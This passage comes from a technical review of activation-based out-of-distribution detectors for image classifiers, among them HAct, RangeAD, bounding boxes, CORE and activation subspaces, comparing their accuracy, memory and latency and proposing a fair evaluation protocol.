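The random subspace may have been at an extra disadvantage. The detector scales every activation vector to length one, so a class's variance along a random direction of ResNet-50 averages at most 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. Shin and Kim add 0.001 to every variance to stabilise the covariance matrix. If they did the same in the random test, the constant outweighed the real variances and made the Mahalanobis distance behave much like ordinary Euclidean distance.

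### Skipping channels in HAct

*HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) reports accuracy and time at several sampling rates. Its score uses the absolute value of each incoming activation times the weight of a connection in a layer. The detector makes a histogram of these values for an input and compares it with the average histogram of the predicted class.

It compares the two histograms using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of products moved times the distance moved. For example, turning (0.5, 0.5, 0) into (0, 0.5, 0.5) takes as much work as moving half of the products two bins, so the distance is 1.

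The detector does this for the final dense layer and one or two convolutional layers before it, and flags the input if any layer exceeds its threshold. A convolutional layer can have between a million and ten billion products, so the detector uses only some of the channels at each end of the connections. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi describe the sampling as uniform and predefined, which suggests regular spacing, such as every 32nd channel. They don't call it random or report repeated draws. The order of channels within a layer is arbitrary, so a regular selection should behave much like a single random draw.

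They trained the small network on eight classes of CIFAR-10 and used the other two, deer and ships, as OOD images. The two larger networks are ImageNet classifiers, with results averaged over four OOD datasets of plants and animals, scenes, and textures. A rate of 1 means no sampling:

| Network | Rate | AUROC | FPR95 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 1 | 93.3% | 28.0% | 92 ms |
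| Small CNN | 2 | 94.4% | 24.0% | 45 ms |
| Small CNN | 4 | 93.0% | 29.0% | 23 ms |
| Small CNN | 8 | 93.0% | 37.0% | 12 ms |
| Small CNN | 16 | 90.9% | 42.0% | 7 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 99.95% | 0.11% | 182 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 32 | 99.98% | 0.03% | 90 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 64 | 99.98% | 0.05% | 48 ms |
| MobileNet-v2 | 16 | 99.97% | 0.09% | 112 ms |
| MobileNet-v2 | 32 | 99.98% | 0.08% | 60 ms |
| MobileNet-v2 | 64 | 99.97% | 0.11% | 35 ms |

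Doubling the rate roughly halves the time. If the rate applies to both ends of the connections, doubling it should cut the number of products fourfold. The time falls by less than that, so either the rate refers to the number of products or part of the work shrinks more slowly.

Sampling rates below 16 took too much computation to test on the two ImageNet networks. Extrapolating from the table suggests that ResNet-50 would need about three seconds per image without sampling. Because no result exists for the whole layer, it is unknown whether sampling reduces accuracy on these networks.

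In the small network, halving the channels raised the AUROC by 1.1 points, but this may be luck, since only one selection of channels was tested at each rate. Between rates 4 and 8, the AUROC stayed at 93.0% while the FPR95 rose from 29% to 37%, so the AUROC alone would not show a considerable loss.

A histogram should remain accurate under sampling because it records only how the sizes of the products are distributed, not which connection each came from. A modest sample is enough to estimate a distribution, and one in a thousand of 100 million products is still 100,000. A covariance between two particular units is lost if either unit is left out, so these results provide little evidence about how well a joint score would work with one channel in 64.

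On ImageNet, HAct had an average FPR95 of 0.03% with ResNet-50, compared with 20.7% for the next best method. There is reason to doubt the ImageNet accuracies, because Mondal and Sundaramoorthi chose the sampling rate on the same OOD datasets that they report. The detector ignores products below a cutoff ε, since ReLU makes so many of them zero, and the researchers chose ε on those datasets too. In ResNet-50's convolutional layer, the FPR95 was 23.3% with ε = 0 and 0.03% with any of three values from 0.0001 to 0.01. MobileNet-v2 was more sensitive to the cutoff, with FPR95s from 0.08% to 28.6% for different values in its two convolutional layers.

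The timings, which don't depend on this tuning, show that the sampled score is still slow. On ResNet-50, it takes 90 ms at rate 32. Only about 6 ms of that doesn't shrink with sampling, so the histograms take up most of the time. But on ResNet-50's final dense layer, they are about 50 times faster to compute than the persistence diagrams of Lacombe and colleagues.

### Range checks on every unit

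RangeAD needs no sampling, because it only checks whether each activation lies within its normal range. Hinkamp and colleagues applied it to Swin-v2, an image transformer trained on ImageNet. They monitored either 17,664 neurons inside the network's blocks or 4,416 at the ends of the blocks. Storing two bounds per neuron takes only 141 KB for the larger set.

Scoring took about 0.013 seconds in both cases, apparently for the whole test set, so monitoring a quarter as many neurons saved no measurable time. These timings exclude the network's forward pass, which the application needs anyway.

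With photographs from ten ImageNet classes as ID data, the AUROC was 99% for optical illusions involving animals. For pictures of space, it was about 96% using neurons inside the blocks and 91% using neurons at the ends of the blocks. That gap doesn't measure the effect of using fewer neurons, since the two sets come from different places in the network. In a separate test on city sounds, with gunshots as OOD data, the AUROC was 88% to 91%, depending on the quantiles.

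These are mostly easy cases. Space pictures are clearly far-OOD, and the ID test images included ImageNet training images that the network had probably been trained on. The competing detectors were separate models, such as autoencoders, so the experiment doesn't show whether range checks beat the energy score or the Mahalanobis distance on the same network.

Hinkamp and colleagues also varied the width of a small classifier for tabular data from 10 to 3,000 neurons per layer and monitored two layers. The AUROC rose quickly at first, peaked at 750 neurons per layer and then fell slightly. Each width required a new network, so a subset of 750 units from the widest one might behave differently. Range checks on untrained networks also beat almost all the competing detectors on average, so even random functions of the input seem to provide useful ranges for tabular data.

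### Bounding boxes

A single range per unit is loose if the unit behaves differently for different kinds of in-distribution input. Suppose a unit outputs about 0 for half of a class's images and about 10 for the rest. A range from 0 to 10 accepts an activation of 5, although no reference image produced a value near 5.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) divide each class into clusters of similar images and record a range for every unit in every cluster. The ranges of one cluster form a box. A new input's score is the number of ranges it falls outside in the best-fitting box of its predicted class.

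Boxes capture some relations between units without covariances, because all of an input's activations must fit within the same box. In the earlier example of two units that rise and fall together, one cluster might contain the images where both are high and another the images where both are low. Activations of 2 and −2 would then fall outside both boxes.

For convolutional layers, Yahiaoui and colleagues summarise each channel's map by its minimum, its maximum and the share of its positions with positive values. They also tested a version that computes a score for every class and averages the scores, weighted by the softmax probabilities. This helps when the classifier splits its probability between similar classes.

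On CIFAR-100, building the boxes took 60 seconds, with 46 spent running the network and 14 on clustering. At test time, running the network on the dataset took 4 seconds and computing the scores took another 0.8, so detection added 20% to the running time.

The detector needs more memory and computation on ImageNet. Each class has about 34 clusters, the square root of its number of training images. With ResNet-50, the detector monitors 2,048 penultimate units and three summaries for each of 2,048 channels. Storing two bounds for each of these 8,192 values in 34,000 boxes takes about 2.2 GB. The averaged version must also check the boxes of all 1,000 classes instead of one, unless it skips classes with negligible probability. The published timings cover only the single-class version on CIFAR-100, while the best ImageNet results come from the averaged version.

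Monitoring more layers did not always help. On CIFAR-100, monitoring three convolutional layers as well as the penultimate layer raised the far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. Both changes are well above the reported spread of under one point. Early layers respond to colours and textures, which are much the same in near-OOD images as in the training data. Leaving out units from unhelpful layers can therefore improve detection even when it saves no time.

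### CORE and the directions a classifier ignores

Yang and colleagues also use every penultimate unit but need only two passes over the activations. To compute their score, CORE, they first remove the part of the activation vector that lies along the predicted class's weights, since that part determines the class's logit. They then measure the angle between the remainder and the average remainder of that class's reference images.

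For example, suppose a class has weights (2, 0, 0) and its average remainder points in the direction (0, 1, 1). Inputs with activations (3, 1, 1) and (3, 1, −1) both give the class a logit of 6, but their remainders are (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1). The first points in the same direction as the average, so its cosine similarity is 1, while the second is at right angles to the average, so its similarity is 0. CORE standardises this similarity and the energy score, then combines them with equal weight.

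The two passes take about 4,000 multiplications for 2,048 units, compared with about four million for the Mahalanobis distance. CORE stores one direction per class, which takes about 8 MB for ImageNet. The shared covariance matrix and class means for the Mahalanobis distance take 25 MB, and a nearest-neighbour index over the full training set takes about 10 GB.

A single pass through ResNet-50 takes roughly four billion multiplications, and the full Mahalanobis distance over its penultimate layer adds only about 0.1%. Using a score that needs fewer multiplications, or only a subset of units, therefore saves no noticeable amount of computation there.

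CORE's accuracy is a better reason to use it. Its AUROC averaged 84.9% over the five combinations of network and training set, compared with 83.6% for the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance, and CORE ranked first on all three ImageNet networks. The angle alone averaged 81.3% and energy alone slightly less, both below CORE, so the two signals complement each other. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-100, however, *COMBOOD* reached 87.7% and CORE only 82.1%.

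*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) divides the activation vector into a significant and an insignificant part. It applies singular value decomposition to the last layer's weights to rank the directions of activation space by how strongly they affect the logits. With 2,048 units and 1,000 logits, at least 1,048 directions have no effect. The method also counts directions with a weak effect as insignificant, and sets the boundary so that the two parts have about the same average length.

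The weak directions separated far-OOD inputs from ID inputs better than the complete activations did. For near-OOD inputs, Zöngür and colleagues got better results by combining the strong directions with a method that reshapes activations, such as ASH or SCALE. Their detector therefore combines a score from each set of directions. The far-OOD result supports the earlier objection to selecting units by gradient.

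The score for the weak directions takes a lot of memory and computation because it compares each input with a random tenth of the training images. For ImageNet, this means storing about 120,000 vectors, or 1 GB, and doing about 250 million multiplications for each input. Both methods also need the values of all the units, because every direction is a mixture of them.

### All units cheaply or a few units jointly

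Shin and Kim and Yahiaoui and colleagues tested three of the same ImageNet networks on the same OOD datasets, and their softmax results are identical. Their other results can therefore stand side by side. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% / 85.2% | 73.5% / 86.0% | 76.8% / 86.3% |
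| Softmax plus 16 directions | 79.3% / 89.6% | 78.1% / 88.4% | 80.0% / 88.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% / 74.1% | 79.0% / 92.7% | 75.2% / 91.5% |
| Length-normalised Mahalanobis | 74.7% / 95.1% | 79.9% / 93.3% | 78.9% / 93.7% |
| Length-normalised Mahalanobis plus 16 directions | 78.2% / 95.5% | 81.1% / 92.3% | 80.9% / 93.0% |
| Boxes, predicted class | 75.5% / 91.8% | 82.0% / 90.5% | 81.3% / 90.8% |
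| Boxes, all classes | 78.6% / 95.1% | 82.3% / 92.0% | 83.0% / 93.0% |

The box scores, which only count violated ranges, beat the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD inputs for all three networks. On far-OOD inputs, the single-class version was about three points behind, and the version with all classes was at most 1.3 points behind. A simple score on all units can therefore match one that needs more computation, at least within a layer or two. The comparison isn't exactly like for like, because on ResNet-50 the boxes also used a convolutional layer.

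The table has no results for a compute-intensive joint score on a few random units. To beat the boxes on near-OOD inputs, such a score would have to do better than the same score on the whole layer. This could happen if there are too few reference inputs for the whole layer or if many of its units are uninformative, but none of these experiments demonstrates it.

Adding a joint score on the 16 directions raised the near-OOD AUROC of the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance by 1.2 to 3.5 points on every network, even though that distance already uses all the units. It also lowered the far-OOD AUROC by about a point on ViT-B/16 and slightly less on Swin-T. The directions are class-specific and come from a trained autoencoder, and random directions gave no such benefit.

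All these measurements cover only one or a few layers. None is of a joint score over units from an entire large network, where using a subset would save the most.

### Reducing the reference data instead

An engineer can also save memory by keeping every unit but using fewer reference images, though this makes detection by nearest-neighbour distance less accurate. The AUROC of 44.8% mentioned earlier for a vision transformer came from a reference set with 1% of the ImageNet training images. Yang and colleagues measured 37.0% with 10% of the images and 77.8% with all of them, so adding reference images does not reliably help until there are a great many.

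Scores that summarise the reference set varied less with its size. As the set grew from 1% to 100% of the images, CORE changed by at most 0.8 points on the three ImageNet networks, and the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance by at most 1.4. *COMBOOD*, which includes a nearest-neighbour score, gained 12.5 points on the vision transformer. The amount of reference data can therefore change which detector appears best.

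Subset scanning has a similar storage problem, because computing exact p-values requires storing every reference activation of every unit. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* replaces the stored activations with one histogram per unit, which has at most ten bins plus a separate bin for any very frequent value, such as the zeros from ReLU.

A histogram gives a range of p-values. Suppose that, out of 99 reference activations, three lie in higher bins than the new activation and five lie in the same bin. Between three and eight reference activations could be at least as high as the new one, so the p-value is between roughly 0.03 and 0.09. When the detector needs a single number, it draws a value from this range.

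The method was tested on a layer with 32,768 units in a network that generates art, with 500 reference inputs. Storing histograms instead of raw activations reduced memory use from 834 MB to 570 MB and the time to compute p-values from 0.033 seconds to 0.009. Building the histograms took 34 seconds, but this is done only once. The memory totals apparently include a large fixed amount, since 1,000 units already needed 669 MB with raw activations and 484 MB with histograms. Going from 1,000 units to 32,768 added 165 MB with raw activations and 86 MB with histograms, so histograms reduce the memory needed per added unit by about half.

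The saving should grow with more reference inputs, because ten bins take the same space for 500 activations as for 500,000. However, all activations in the top bin get the same range of p-values. This loses detail in the extreme tail, which matters most to higher criticism and to any detector that ranks units by p-value.

With histograms, the AUROC stayed close to that of exact p-values in three detection tasks. The tests on the art network used only 1,000 of its 32,768 units, and the paper doesn't explain how it selected them or whether using every unit would have given better results. Running time still grows in proportion to the number of units, so a fixed subset would save time and memory beyond what the histograms save.

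### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test would compare at least five detectors on the same network: a marginal score on all units, a joint score on all units, the same joint score on a random subset, a score on the most extreme units, and extreme selection from a random pool. All of them should use the same layers and reference inputs. Otherwise, a difference of several points may come from the layer, as with the bounding boxes, or from the reference set, as with nearest neighbours. Yang and colleagues control for the reference set by giving every detector the same calibration images.

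Evaluating a random subset also requires several draws. If the AUROC has a standard deviation of one point across draws, the average of ten draws has a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect a one-point advantage. The study should report the spread and the worst draw as well as the average, because a deployed detector uses only one draw.

No setting should depend on the OOD data used for the final results. This applies to the number of units, the cutoff, the layers and any constant added to the covariance matrix. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi break this rule openly, but it is also easy to break by accident. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use the benchmark's separate tuning images, yet they justify their choice of layers with results on CIFAR OOD datasets that also appear in their final comparison.

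The results should report AUROC and FPR95 separately for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Controlled sparse and dense shifts, made by altering known numbers of activations, would also help by showing whether extreme selection performs best where the theory predicts. Natural images can't show this because nobody knows in advance how many units they affect.

A single running time isn't enough to compare costs. At least four figures matter:

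- **Fitting time.** This covers collecting the reference activations, computing the statistics and any search. For bounding boxes on CIFAR-100, running the network took three times as long as clustering.
- **Memory.** The figure should include the stored statistics, any reference vectors and the peak during fitting. A covariance matrix may need more space while it is being inverted than afterwards.
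- **Activation transfer.** A detector on a different processor from the network has to move the activations. In a language model with 131,072 monitored units at 2 bytes each, 1,000 tokens produce 262 MB, which takes about 10 ms at 25 GB per second. A fixed subset of 512 units produces 1 MB and takes 0.04 ms.
- **Added latency.** This is the extra delay for a user, measured for single inputs as well as for batches. A score that takes negligible time per image in a large batch can still delay a single request noticeably.

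None of the timings above lists transfer time separately. Transferring less data could be a considerable advantage of fixed subsets over extreme selection, even for marginal scores. Most of this advantage disappears if the detector runs on the same processor as the network.

Comparing detectors at equal memory and latency would show whether modeling the relations among a few units detects out-of-distribution inputs better than checking many units separately. Comparing them at equal numbers of units would be unfair, because a joint score needs far more memory per unit than a marginal one.
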